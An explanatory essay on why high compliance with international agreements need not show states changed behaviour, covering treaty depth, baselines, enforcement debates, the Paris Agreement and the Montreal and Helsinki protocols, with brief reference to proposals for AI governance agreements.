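# When States Keep the Promises They Set Themselves: Does High Compliance Show Restraint, and What Would It Show for AI?

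## What is the difference between keeping a promise and changing behaviour?

States mostly keep the promises they make to one another in treaties and joint declarations. Louis Henkin, an American scholar of international law, wrote that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". This does not show how much they changed their behaviour to do so. States write their own international obligations, alone or together, and no higher legislature can impose a rule on a state that refuses it. A government can therefore promise something it already meant to do, and keep the promise without acting much differently than it would have otherwise.

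A state can keep a promise without showing restraint. It shows restraint when it gives up or delays something it would otherwise have done, or pays for something it would otherwise have left unpaid. Distinguishing restraint from a promise to do what the state would have done anyway is harder than checking whether it kept its word, because it requires judging what would have happened without the promise. Political scientists and international lawyers took up this problem in the 1990s, often by studying environmental treaties, and they distinguish several ideas that people tend to treat as one.

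### Compliance and effectiveness

Compliance means that behaviour matches what a commitment asks, whatever the reason. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, starts from a similar definition that the political scientist Oran Young gave in 1979. Compliance can be hard to establish, because negotiators often leave a text open to several readings and governments can be deliberately vague about what they are doing. A numerical limit makes this somewhat easier, though someone still has to count honestly.

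The phrase "whatever the reason" matters because, as Raustiala (2000) points out in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, a state can comply without doing anything if the rule describes what it already does. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly the level of the industry's demand. Compliance was nearly perfect (apart from the Soviet Union, which later evidence suggests falsified its catch data), but the quotas changed almost nothing. States can also comply by luck. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution fell with their output, which put them in full compliance with many environmental treaties that they had done nothing to carry out.

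These cases lack effectiveness. Some scholars call an agreement effective only if it solves the problem that prompted it, but so many other things affect whether a problem gets solved that this test is often unusable. Raustiala prefers a more modest test, in which a rule is effective to the degree that it leads to observable, desired changes in behaviour. Any such claim needs a baseline, also called the counterfactual or business as usual, which is an estimate of what a state would have done without the agreement. Raustiala concludes that compliance will be high and effectiveness low where a legal standard is at or below the level that states would have reached anyway. On this reading, Henkin's line could even count against international law, since rules that merely mirrored state behaviour would produce perfect compliance without changing what states do.

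A rule can also change behaviour without being met. Los Angeles tried for decades to meet US federal air standards and failed, but the number of days a year on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated fewer than sixty by 1999. Raustiala thinks the Clean Air Act was partly responsible, though he allows that other factors may have contributed. He also gives the everyday example of speed limits, which most drivers break, though most probably still drive more slowly than they would without them.

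Montana came close to testing that last guess in the 1990s, when it replaced its numerical daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. The share of motorists travelling above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the first months. Part of that rise may reflect a change in who was on the road, since most of the fast drivers came from other states and some may have come because the limit had gone. Even a real before-and-after comparison therefore leaves room for dispute about how people would have driven without the old limit.

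### Two states, one limit

Suppose two states each carry on some harmful activity, and each would carry on 100 units of it next year without an agreement (the baseline). State A pledges to stay at or below 98 units and ends the year at 97. State B pledges to stay at or below 70 and ends the year at 80.

Depth is how far a commitment requires a state to depart from its baseline, so it equals the baseline minus the pledge. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) introduced this sense of the term in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* to compare treaties by how much they require. Effect is how far a state's behaviour departs from the baseline because of the agreement, so it equals the baseline minus what the state did.

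| | Baseline | Pledge | Actual | Depth | Effect | Complied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 100 | 98 | 97 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| State B | 100 | 70 | 80 | 30 | 20 | No |

State A kept its promise with one unit to spare, while State B missed its target by ten units. But State B refrained from nearly seven times as much of the harmful activity as State A did, so ranking the two by compliance would put them in the wrong order.

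The compliance rate of this small agreement is one in two. If State B had pledged 80 instead of 70, the rate would have been perfect without either state acting differently. If State B had pledged and delivered 100, the rate would also have been perfect, but the total effect would have dropped from 23 units to 3. This is the sense in which Raustiala calls compliance levels largely an artefact of the standard that states choose.

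A pledge can also be looser than the baseline. If State A had pledged 105, it could have done what it would have done anyway and still come in five units under its limit. Those five units are slack, the amount by which a pledged limit exceeds the baseline. An agreement whose commitments have little or no depth is called shallow cooperation, and a pledge with slack is the extreme case.

A line of algebra shows why compliance and effect come apart so easily. Take effect minus depth:

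(baseline − actual) − (baseline − pledge) = pledge − actual

The baseline cancels out, leaving the compliance test, which a state passes when its actual level is no higher than its pledge. An inspector can therefore establish compliance without knowing what the state would otherwise have done, which makes compliance relatively easy to measure. For the same reason, compliance alone does not show whether the pledge changed the state's behaviour. State A would have passed at 97 units whether its baseline had been 100, 150 or 97.

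The last of those possibilities matters a good deal because the baseline, which is given in the example, has to be estimated in practice, and the estimate can be wrong. If State A would really have come in at 97 with no agreement, an error of only three units, then the agreement had no effect and the pledge had a unit of slack. For State B, the estimate would have to be wrong by twenty units before the effect disappeared. A rough baseline is therefore good enough for judging deep commitments, but judging shallow ones takes a precision that analysts can rarely offer. Analysts also have to update the baseline as circumstances change. A recession that would have happened with or without the agreement lowers what the state would have done anyway. Anyone still using the forecast from before the recession will credit the agreement with the reduction the recession caused, as a careless reader of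 the post-Soviet pollution figures might.

### Pledge-and-review: the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, which covers almost every country, is the leading case of a treaty whose members set their own targets. Under this arrangement, called pledge-and-review, each state also reports on its commitment, and others review the reports. For Paris's predecessor, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, negotiators agreed a legally binding emissions limit for each of 37 industrialised and formerly communist states and for the European Union. The limits averaged 5 per cent below 1990 emissions over 2008 to 2012.

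Under the *Paris Agreement*, which is part of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), each party submits a nationally determined contribution (NDC) every five years, setting out what it intends to do about its emissions. The treaty's secretariat records the NDC in a public registry. The party then reports regularly on its emissions and its progress towards the NDC, technical experts review the reports, and the other parties discuss them. Every five years, beginning in 2023, all the parties together assess how close their combined efforts come to meeting the treaty's temperature goal, and the result is supposed to inform the next round of NDCs. The review must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive", and the committee that promotes compliance has similar instructions.

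In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, distinguished two kinds of duty that states have under the Paris Agreement. Under an obligation of result, a state is in breach if it fails to bring about a particular outcome. Under an obligation of conduct, it must make its best efforts, and it is not in breach if it used all the means at its disposal and still fell short. States have obligations of result to prepare, submit and maintain a nationally determined contribution (NDC), to account for it afterwards, and to submit a new one every five years. They have an obligation of conduct to take domestic measures with the aim of meeting the NDC. They have no obligation to reach the target, and the Court says explicitly that the treaty does not require a guarantee that they will. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*,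 likewise describes the duties on cutting emissions as binding obligations of conduct.

A state may therefore miss its own target without breaching a legal duty, but it is in breach if it never files the paperwork, even if it hits the target. For this reason, the phrase "compliance with an NDC" can mislead. Here it means that a state meets the target it set itself, however a court would judge its efforts. States do not always fulfil the filing duty either. Grist, an American environmental news site, reported in September 2025 that the vast majority of countries had missed that February's deadline for new NDCs and that only about fifty had formally submitted one.

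The Court rejected some governments' argument that they were free to define the content of their NDCs. Under the treaty, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". In the Court's view, those words set a stringent standard, under which each state must do its utmost and NDCs taken together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. If governments accepted this reading, they would have to treat deliberately shallow pledges as unlawful. But the opinion is advisory, the standard varies with each country's circumstances and history of emissions, and the Court did not specify exactly what the highest possible ambition would be in a given case. The treaty also gives no committee the power to send back a weak NDC.

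The requirement of progression has a further gap, because it compares a pledge with the previous pledge rather than with the baseline. A country with a baseline of 100 might pledge 98, a depth of 2. Five years later, cheap solar power has lowered its baseline to 90, and it pledges 92. The new pledge is six units tighter than the old one, so it meets the requirement, but the depth of 2 has become a slack of 2. Only the clause on highest possible ambition would rule this out, and applying that clause means estimating what the country would have done anyway.

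Palacio (2026), in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, proposes the climate treaty as a model for governing AI, and the version of her essay in the Global Leadership Foundation's *What AI Governance Demands* counts voluntary commitments among the features worth borrowing. The Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* makes the usual case for self-set targets, that they probably drew in countries that Kyoto's negotiated limits had put off. Governments already sign voluntary statements on AI. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, according to Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Marks Historic Global Push For Collaborative AI* (2026). Palacio wants verification as well as pledges, and verification would help to settle whether a state had done what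 it said. In the example, inspectors could confirm State A's 97 units, but they would need another way to find out about the 100.

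## Why might a high compliance rate be a sign of shallow cooperation?

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, thought that the compliance record could give a rough idea of how much states had changed their behaviour, even when an analyst cannot observe the baseline. They reasoned that states usually write treaties to bring about behaviour that eases some problem, so compliance "may be a fair first approximation surrogate for effectiveness". They knew that the whaling quotas were a counterexample. Three years later, Downs and colleagues argued that a high compliance rate could just as well be a sign that states had promised very little.

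### The managerial school

Abram Chayes was a law professor at Harvard, and Antonia Handler Chayes was a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force. Their critics grouped them with several other scholars as the "managerial" school because they regarded most treaty breaches as problems to manage rather than offences to punish.

Chayes and Chayes did not claim to have measured compliance. They noted that people often repeat Henkin's line, but nobody seems to have supplied evidence for it, and it is hard to see how anyone would do the counting. Iraq, for example, had invaded Iran and Kuwait but had always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Chayes and Chayes therefore treated the idea that states generally comply as a working assumption, and they gave reasons for finding it plausible. Officials have little time to weigh the pros and cons of every obligation again, so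 they tend to follow the established rule. Governments also regard treaties as binding, so an official who wants to break one has to make the case for doing so. And a state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests, so the treaties it does sign usually suit it to some degree.

On this view, states that fall short have seldom decided to cheat. Often the text is ambiguous. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main post-war trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection, US trade lawyers devised a way for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and it was arguable whether this broke the rule. Other states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption, and most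 of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help with reporting. Circumstances also shift, and the social and economic changes a treaty requires can take years, so a state may look less compliant at a given moment than it will turn out to be.

Based on this diagnosis, Chayes and Chayes recommended better procedures for settling disputes, financial and technical help, more openness about what each state is doing, and persistent persuasion. They thought sanctions were costly and hard to organise, doubted that they worked, and pointed out that governments rarely use them.

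Downs and colleagues accepted that states mostly complied with existing treaties, and that they did so with little enforcement. But they disputed the inference that more demanding treaties could also do without enforcement.

### Easy pieces

Downs and colleagues tell a story about a school board member who doubts that budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 per cent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra that can no longer rehearse will probably choose easier music to avoid embarrassing itself. If her district's orchestras have switched from Mahler to Haydn, she can learn very little about how well they play by counting mistakes.

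States can choose from an unlimited set of possible agreements, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect members to keep breaking. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states will keep almost any agreement without enforcement, or that they only make agreements that need little enforcement. The rate alone does not show which explanation is right, because it is distorted by states' choice of which commitments to make, a problem known as a selection effect.

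Chayes and Chayes had also written that states may refuse strict rules when they doubt that others will comply, and may settle for looser ones. They expected states to comply partly because states can stay out of treaties they don't want. Downs and colleagues argue that this freedom makes compliance less impressive. The two camps agree on much of how treaties come about, but disagree about what can be concluded from the compliance record.

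To compare the orchestras fairly, the board member would have to account for how difficult the music was. For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is depth. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it by comparing what a treaty requires with the situation when states signed it, or with the trend before then. They admit that both estimates are crude.

### Why deeper cuts need stronger threats

The orchestra story shows that compliance might mislead. To show why states would choose shallow treaties, Downs and colleagues model two states that set tariffs on each other's goods. Each state gains when the other lowers its tariff, but would rather keep its own high, for instance because protected industries reward politicians for it. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which both states do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best if it cheats while the other cooperates.

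Without a treaty, both states set tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage, and the states then deal with each other period after period. If one cheats, it gains for one period. The other then abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and both go back to high tariffs. The treaty survives only if a state that cheats would lose at least as much during this punishment as it gained by cheating.

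Let *g* be the one-period gain from cheating, *b* the benefit that the treaty brings each state in every period it holds, and *n* the number of punishment periods. The condition is then:

g ≤ b × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ)

The discount factor of 0.95 means that a loss one period from now counts for 95 per cent as much as the same loss today, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent. One period of punishment is worth 0.95 times the treaty's benefit, and two periods are worth about 1.85 times. Because distant losses count for less and less, the threat to abandon the treaty forever is worth only 19 times the benefit, and no shorter punishment is worth more.

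Whether the threat is enough depends on how deep the tariff cut is. Before the treaty, each state already has the tariff it likes best, given what the other is charging. A small cut therefore does it little harm, and it would gain almost nothing by reversing it. As the cut deepens, each state moves further from the tariff it prefers, and the gain from cheating grows quickly. The paper's appendix approximates this gain, for tariffs near the starting point, as proportional to the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the gain. The benefit of the treaty grows more slowly.

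With the paper's illustrative numbers, a 5 per cent cut in tariffs needs a threat of only two periods of punishment, and deeper cuts need longer punishment. The deepest cut that the states can sustain, even if punishment lasts for ever, is 37.19 per cent. Past that point, a state would gain more by cheating than it could lose from the punishment.

The exact ceiling depends on the example's assumptions about the two economies and the discount factor. The model is also simpler than real enforcement. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that a punishment can be a fine, a withheld loan or a loss of reputation as well as retaliation in kind. He also notes that when states cannot be sure who has cheated, one may retaliate against a violation that never took place and set off a spiral of retaliation. It therefore makes sense to wait for stronger evidence before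 punishing.

Where states cannot or will not organise punishment, only shallow treaties are stable, and states that foresee this will not bother to negotiate deep ones. The existing treaties will then show excellent compliance and hardly any enforcement. This pattern could arise because enforcement is unimportant, as the managerial school concluded when it found the same pattern, but it would also arise if enforcement were so important that states avoided any agreement that needed it.

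### Evidence from trade, Europe and the environment

Because the same compliance record fits both theories, Downs and colleagues looked for evidence that would distinguish them. If they were right, enforcement should become stronger wherever the rules in a policy area become more demanding. They thought trade and European integration were the best places to look, because cooperation in both had steadily deepened.

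Under the GATT, either party to a dispute could veto a ruling against it, and members formally authorised sanctions only once. The Uruguay Round cut trade barriers much further, created the World Trade Organization (WTO) and removed the veto. A panel's ruling now took effect unless every member rejected it, and an injured state could retaliate automatically if the offender neither withdrew the measure nor paid compensation. Downs and colleagues infer from the history of the negotiations that governments would not have accepted the deeper obligations without this stronger enforcement. In Europe, member states strengthened the European Court of Justice's power to monitor and punish breaches when they agreed to the closer integration of the Maastricht Treaty.

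Both cases fit the theory, but they do not prove that enforcement made the deeper cooperation possible. Governments that had become keener on free trade or a united Europe might have wanted stricter rules and stronger courts for the same reason. States may also insist on enforcement when they deepen an agreement because they mistakenly think they need it, as Downs concedes in his later article.

Downs and colleagues also examined why states break treaties. They expected selection to distort a sample of violations less than a sample of treaties, since treaties that tempt states to cheat should appear among the violations even if they are rare overall. In trade, they found that confusion and incapacity explained little. The United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus imports, and the European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, mainly because domestic interest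 groups wanted protection. Eleven international fisheries commissions had similar trouble with weakly enforced rules. Many of the worst offenders were rich states that could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little point in restraining their own fishermen if other countries would not restrain theirs.

Downs and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these examples, which count against the claim that violations are hardly ever deliberate but do not show how common deliberate violations are. They also classed several cold-war arms treaties and the Montreal Protocol as shallow, a more contentious judgement because it depends on what states would have done without the treaties.

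Downs later reported a more systematic test he had carried out with two colleagues. They took fifty multilateral environmental agreements from a United Nations register, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement separately for enforcement and depth. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, statistically significant at the 1 per cent level, which means that differences in one score account for about 55 per cent of the variation in the other.

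This is a strong relationship, but the depth score measures how much behaviour changed between the signing and recent published accounts of the agreement's impact. That is closer to the agreement's effect than to depth in the usual sense, which is how much change an agreement requires. Because the baseline was the situation at signing, an agreement would get credit for any decline already under way. Downs himself calls the measure "admittedly crude".

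The scoring also allows two explanations for the correlation between depth and enforcement. States may attach stronger enforcement to agreements that require more of them, as the theory predicts, or they may change their behaviour more when enforcement is strong, even if the agreement requires no more. Either explanation would count against the view that enforcement is irrelevant. But the correlation is weaker support for the claim that unenforced agreements require little, because a demanding agreement that everyone ignored would score as shallow.

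Downs also warns against concluding much from how rarely states punish one another. A threat that works does not have to be carried out, so rare punishment can be a sign of successful deterrence. Formal records can also miss threats. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States unilaterally imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to the GATT.

### How much can an observer learn from a kept pledge?

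The argument so far suggests that a kept pledge is some evidence of shallowness, and a small calculation gives a sense of how much. Suppose an observer thinks a pledge equally likely to be shallow or deep. States keep 95 per cent of shallow pledges, and without enforcement they keep only 50 per cent of deep ones. These numbers are invented for the purpose of illustration. When the observer learns that a state has kept its pledge, the probability that the pledge was shallow becomes:

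(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.725 ≈ 66%

So learning that a state kept its pledge should raise the observer's probability that the pledge was shallow from one half to about two thirds. If strong enforcement raises the share of deep pledges that states keep to 90 per cent, that probability rises only to 51 per cent, and the observer has learned almost nothing about whether the pledge was shallow.

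| | Weak enforcement | Strong enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deep pledges that states keep | 50% | 90% |
| Chance that a kept pledge was shallow | 66% | 51% |
| Chance that a broken pledge was deep | 91% | 67% |

The contrast is sharper for a whole record than for a single pledge. Suppose states keep 90 per cent of a large set of pledges. If enforcement is weak, about 89 per cent of the pledges must be shallow, because a set with more deep pledges would have a lower compliance rate. If enforcement is strong, every pledge could be deep. The same record is therefore consistent with almost no depth or a great deal, and an observer has to know how strong enforcement was before drawing any conclusion.

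Near-perfect compliance can accompany an expensive change when enforcement is strong, as it did with oil tankers. From 1954, an international treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but compliance was poor for more than twenty years. In 1978, governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would no longer mix with oil. The tanks were expensive for shipowners, yet compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to how easily port authorities could check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that the authorities could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. These explanations are compatible, because inspection and the threat of detention make each other more effective.

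High compliance without enforcement does not always mean that cooperation is shallow. When countries agree on a procedure for handling emergencies at sea or transferring money between banks, each wants to follow the same rules as the others and would gain nothing by departing from them. Such an agreement can change behaviour a good deal without threats. Downs and colleagues restrict their argument to treaties that require states to cut back on something, such as tariffs or pollution, where states usually gain by cheating. They say the argument "fizzles" if temptations to cheat are much less common than game theorists assume.

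The two schools would disagree most about the 50 per cent figure in the calculation. If the managerial school is right, states would keep deep pledges nearly as often as shallow ones even without enforcement, so compliance would be no guide to depth. The best test would be to compare many pairs of deep agreements that differed only in whether anyone enforced them. Downs points out that this is hardly possible if states seldom make deep agreements without enforcement. The fisheries commissions and the old GATT come closest, and their compliance problems support his view, but they are only a handful of cases.

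Starting from even odds may also be wrong. If states avoid deep pledges that nobody will enforce, an observer should suspect that an unenforced pledge is shallow before anyone has kept or broken it. An observer who starts with an 80 per cent probability that the pledge is shallow would reach 88 per cent on learning that the state had kept it. Most of that suspicion comes from the lack of enforcement rather than from the compliance.

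A missed target was not necessarily ambitious. The table gives a 91 per cent chance that a broken, unenforced pledge was deep, but that figure depends heavily on the assumption that states almost never fail to keep shallow pledges. The managerial school's explanations of failure apply to easy promises as well as hard ones. A government without enough trained staff may fail to file even a simple report, and an unexpected boom can push emissions above a limit that had looked generous. If states kept only 75 per cent of their shallow pledges, the 91 per cent would fall to 67.

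Because of these difficulties, some scholars have given up on compliance as a measure. *Against Compliance*, by the political scientist Lisa Martin, argues that compliance is the wrong variable for studying how international law affects states, according to a summary on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. Putnam (2019) calls discarding compliance an over-correction that makes the influence of law harder to observe. The calculation gives Putnam some support, since compliance does reveal something when combined with an estimate of enforcement, though seldom enough to establish how deep the cooperation is.

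A shallow agreement can still be worthwhile. Downs and colleagues do not object to modest agreements in themselves, and allow that even a little regulation may bring large benefits. Chayes and Chayes add that a loose first treaty may be the start of more serious efforts. Downs examined fourteen environmental agreements that began in roughly this way, with broad membership and soft obligations. The typical one achieved significantly less than the typical agreement among seven that started with fewer members and stronger enforcement. Nearly a third of the fourteen appeared to have achieved nothing, but the rest brought about at least some change.

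## How do researchers estimate what states would have done without an agreement?

Researchers can use several baselines. The crudest is the situation at signing, which Downs used for his fifty environmental agreements. Every baseline rests on an assumption that nobody can check directly, because nobody can observe the same state over the same years without the agreement.

### Five baselines for one country

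Suppose that a country joined a pollution agreement in 1985 while two others stayed out. Their emissions, in invented units, were as follows.

| | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 100 | 90 | 72 |
| Outsider P | 100 | 95 | 93 |
| Outsider Q | 100 | 75 | 61 |

If the baseline is the level at signing, 90, the agreement's effect by 1990 is 18 units. This baseline leaves out any change that would have happened after signing without the agreement, though Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, concede that it is enticing because it is easy to find.

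An analyst can instead extend the earlier trend. The member's emissions fell by 10 units between 1980 and 1985, so they might have fallen by another 10 by 1990. That gives a baseline of 80 and an effect of 8. This works only if whatever drove the trend would have continued at the same pace without the agreement.

Economists often prefer to model what a government would choose if it considered only its own costs and benefits. Suppose the member would emit 100 units with no controls. Removing the first unit costs $1 million, the second $2 million and so on, and each unit emitted does $24 million of damage at home and $16 million abroad. A self-interested government would remove 24 units and stop, since the 25th would cost more than it saved at home. The baseline is then 76 units, and the agreement's effect is only 4. When every state makes its own best choice given what the others are doing,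 economists call the result a Nash equilibrium. To calculate it, the analyst has to know the costs and guess how much each government cares about the damage.

The remaining methods use the outsiders. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the analyst subtracts the outsiders' average change from the member's change. After 1985 the outsiders' average fell by 8 units and the member's emissions fell by 18, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 10 units. This assumes that without the agreement the member's emissions would have moved in parallel with the outsiders' average. That is doubtful here, because the outsiders' average was falling faster than the member's emissions before 1985.

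Synthetic control is one way to avoid this problem. The analyst looks for a weighted average of non-members that matched the member before the agreement. Three parts of P to one part of Q gives 100 in 1980 and 90 in 1985, a perfect match. The same average gives 85 in 1990, so the estimated effect is 13. The analyst assumes that, without the agreement, the average would have continued to match the member after 1985. The method also needs a long record and many comparable non-members, and AI is too new a subject to have either.

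| Method | Baseline for 1990 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Level at signing | 90 | 18 |
| Earlier trend | 80 | 8 |
| Self-interested choice | 76 | 4 |
| Difference-in-differences | 82 | 10 |
| Synthetic control | 85 | 13 |

Everyone agrees that the member emitted 72 units. The estimates of what the agreement achieved still differ by a factor of more than four.

### The Oslo-Potsdam score

An effect of 4 units could be a lot or a little, depending on how much was worth doing. Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, therefore measured the effect as a share of what a perfect regime would have achieved. (A regime, in this literature, is the set of treaties and institutions that govern a problem.) Their formula became known as the Oslo-Potsdam solution:

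effectiveness = (actual performance − no-regime outcome) / (collective optimum − no-regime outcome)

The no-regime outcome is the baseline, here the cut a state would have made anyway. The collective optimum is the cut that is best for all the countries together. In the example, the optimum is 40 units, the amount a government would remove if it counted damage abroad as well as at home. The member removed 28 units and, under the self-interest model, would have removed 24 anyway. The score is (28 − 24) / (40 − 24), or 0.25, on a scale from 0 for no effect to 1 for a perfect regime.

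Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to acid rain in Europe. Sulphur dioxide from burning coal and oil drifts across borders and damages lakes and forests. European and North American governments agreed to little more than general principles in a 1979 convention on air pollution. The 1985 Helsinki Protocol required the states that ratified it to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

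To estimate what would have happened without the regime, research teams in ten countries interviewed officials, environmental campaigners and academics. A long-standing expert on the regime answered the same questions for every country, and Helm and Sprinz averaged the two sources where they differed. They estimated that emissions across 25 countries would have fallen by 41 per cent without the regime. Emissions actually fell by 49 per cent, and the collective optimum was a cut of 62 per cent. The regime therefore achieved 8 of the 21 percentage points between the no-regime estimate and the optimum, which gives a score of 0.38 with these rounded figures (Helm and Sprinz report 0.39).

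The score is sensitive to the first of those numbers:

| Assumed cut without the regime | Score, if the optimum stays at 62% |
|---|---|
| 35% | 0.52 |
| 41% | 0.38 |
| 45% | 0.24 |
| 49% | 0 |

If the experts were eight points too pessimistic about what governments would have done alone, the regime achieved nothing. In practice the optimum would move too, because Helm and Sprinz derive it from the no-regime estimate. They assume that each government would have cut pollution until a further cut cost more than it was worth to that country, and they infer from known costs how much each government valued avoiding damage. To find the optimum, they add up those values across all the countries that the pollution reaches and assume that each extra unit of pollution does more harm than the last. If each unit does the same harm, the optimum rises to 76 per cent and the score drops to 0.24.

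A country's compliance can reveal little about an agreement's effect. France ratified the Helsinki Protocol and cut its emissions by 66 per cent, more than twice what it had promised, but it would have cut them by an estimated 65 per cent without the regime. Helm and Sprinz's estimates imply that every western European ratifier they scored would have cut by more than 30 per cent anyway, so the protocol's limit required no extra cuts from any of them. The eight-point effect across Europe must therefore have come from something else, such as shared research or diplomatic pressure.

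### Young's objections

Oran Young, the political scientist whose definition of compliance Simmons used, doubted that anyone could measure the formula's two reference points, the Nash equilibrium and the collective optimum. Some games have several Nash equilibria, so the model may not give a single baseline. Young also thought the Nash equilibrium was a worst case because it left no room for states to cooperate without the regime, so using it as the baseline would make any regime look more effective than it was. The baseline also left out population, technology and economic change. People disagree about what the collective optimum is, and a regime could score well even if its side effects did more harm than good.

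Hovi and colleagues accepted that multiple equilibria were a real problem, and added that small changes in a model's assumptions can produce a very different equilibrium. They rejected the charge that the baseline was a worst case, because the experts knew how much states were cooperating before the regime began and could take that into account. They agreed that no model includes everything that matters, but replied that this is true of every theory in political science and that Young had not offered a better baseline.

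They also argued that researchers mostly want to compare regimes, or the same regime at different times. If the baselines are all wrong by about the same amount, the ranking may still be correct. That is a reasonable defence for ranking regimes, but it doesn't help establish whether one particular agreement changed anything, because without a comparison the error in its baseline doesn't cancel out.

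Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, doubted that a faulty measure was better than none. Hovi and colleagues replied that the score was imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. Their most useful suggestion was that researchers should try several methods on the same case and, where the answers differ widely, find out why. The ozone and acid rain treaties have since been studied in roughly this way, though mostly by researchers who disagreed with one another.

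### The Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, asked whether the treaty was needed to explain the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s. The ozone layer is a public good because it protects everyone, whoever pays to preserve it. If each government were acting in its own interest, countries that were richer or cared more about the problem should have cut more. In the working-paper version, Sandler and Murdoch report that national income and two measures of how much countries cared explained most of the variation in the cuts, and conclude that the cuts were consistent with governments acting alone.

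The result fit economic theory. In an influential 1994 model, the economist Scott Barrett had shown that when many countries share a problem, a treaty can keep them all as members only if they gain little from it compared with acting separately. But this fit is weak evidence, because rich countries might also make the largest cuts under a cooperative deal if the members expected richer countries to do more.

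The data are also in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found that many of the emissions figures were estimates rather than reported measurements. These estimates showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations, and the estimation method may itself have created the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments at the time were working from the same figures. That may justify using the figures to model governments' decisions, but it does not show how far emissions fell. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the paths emissions would have followed with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

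Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, their finding covers only the run-up to the treaty and its original terms. It does not show that states would have made the later commitments without an agreement. In 1990 the members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

### Sulphur: the same treaty, opposite answers

Researchers have studied the Helsinki Protocol more often and disagree about it more sharply. According to Isaksen's (2018) review, *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) followed 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994 and found that ratifying countries cut their emissions a good deal, but that the protocol had no significant effect. For Helsinki's successor, the 1994 Oslo Protocol, Finus and Tjøtta (2003) simulated self-interested behaviour and found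 that the targets were very close to what governments would have chosen alone.

Two versions of one paper reached different conclusions about the Helsinki and Oslo Protocols. In *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They compared yearly percentage changes in emissions between countries that had ratified and countries that had not, allowing each country its own steady rate of growth or decline. To see how easily chance could produce such a gap, they also estimated an "effect" for each of 1,000 randomly generated sets of ratifiers. They concluded that the Helsinki Protocol had cut emissions by about 3 per cent a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4. In the version published under the same title, Aakvik and Tjøtta (2011) allowed each country's rate of growth or decline to change over time, and found no significant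 effect of either protocol.

Allowing for different trends makes sense because countries whose emissions are already falling may be the most likely to sign. But if an agreement makes emissions fall gradually faster, a flexible trend curve will follow that decline, and the analyst will mistake the agreement's effect for what the country would have done anyway. Isaksen reran the comparison and found that this problem was the main reason for the null result. The choices of starting year and of non-members also mattered.

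Isaksen used synthetic control instead, with estimates of emissions for every country from 1970 to 2008. She left out countries that the collapse of the Soviet bloc had disrupted. In 1985, the ratifiers' sulphur emissions were on average 23 per cent below those of their synthetic counterparts, and in 1990 they were 22 per cent below.

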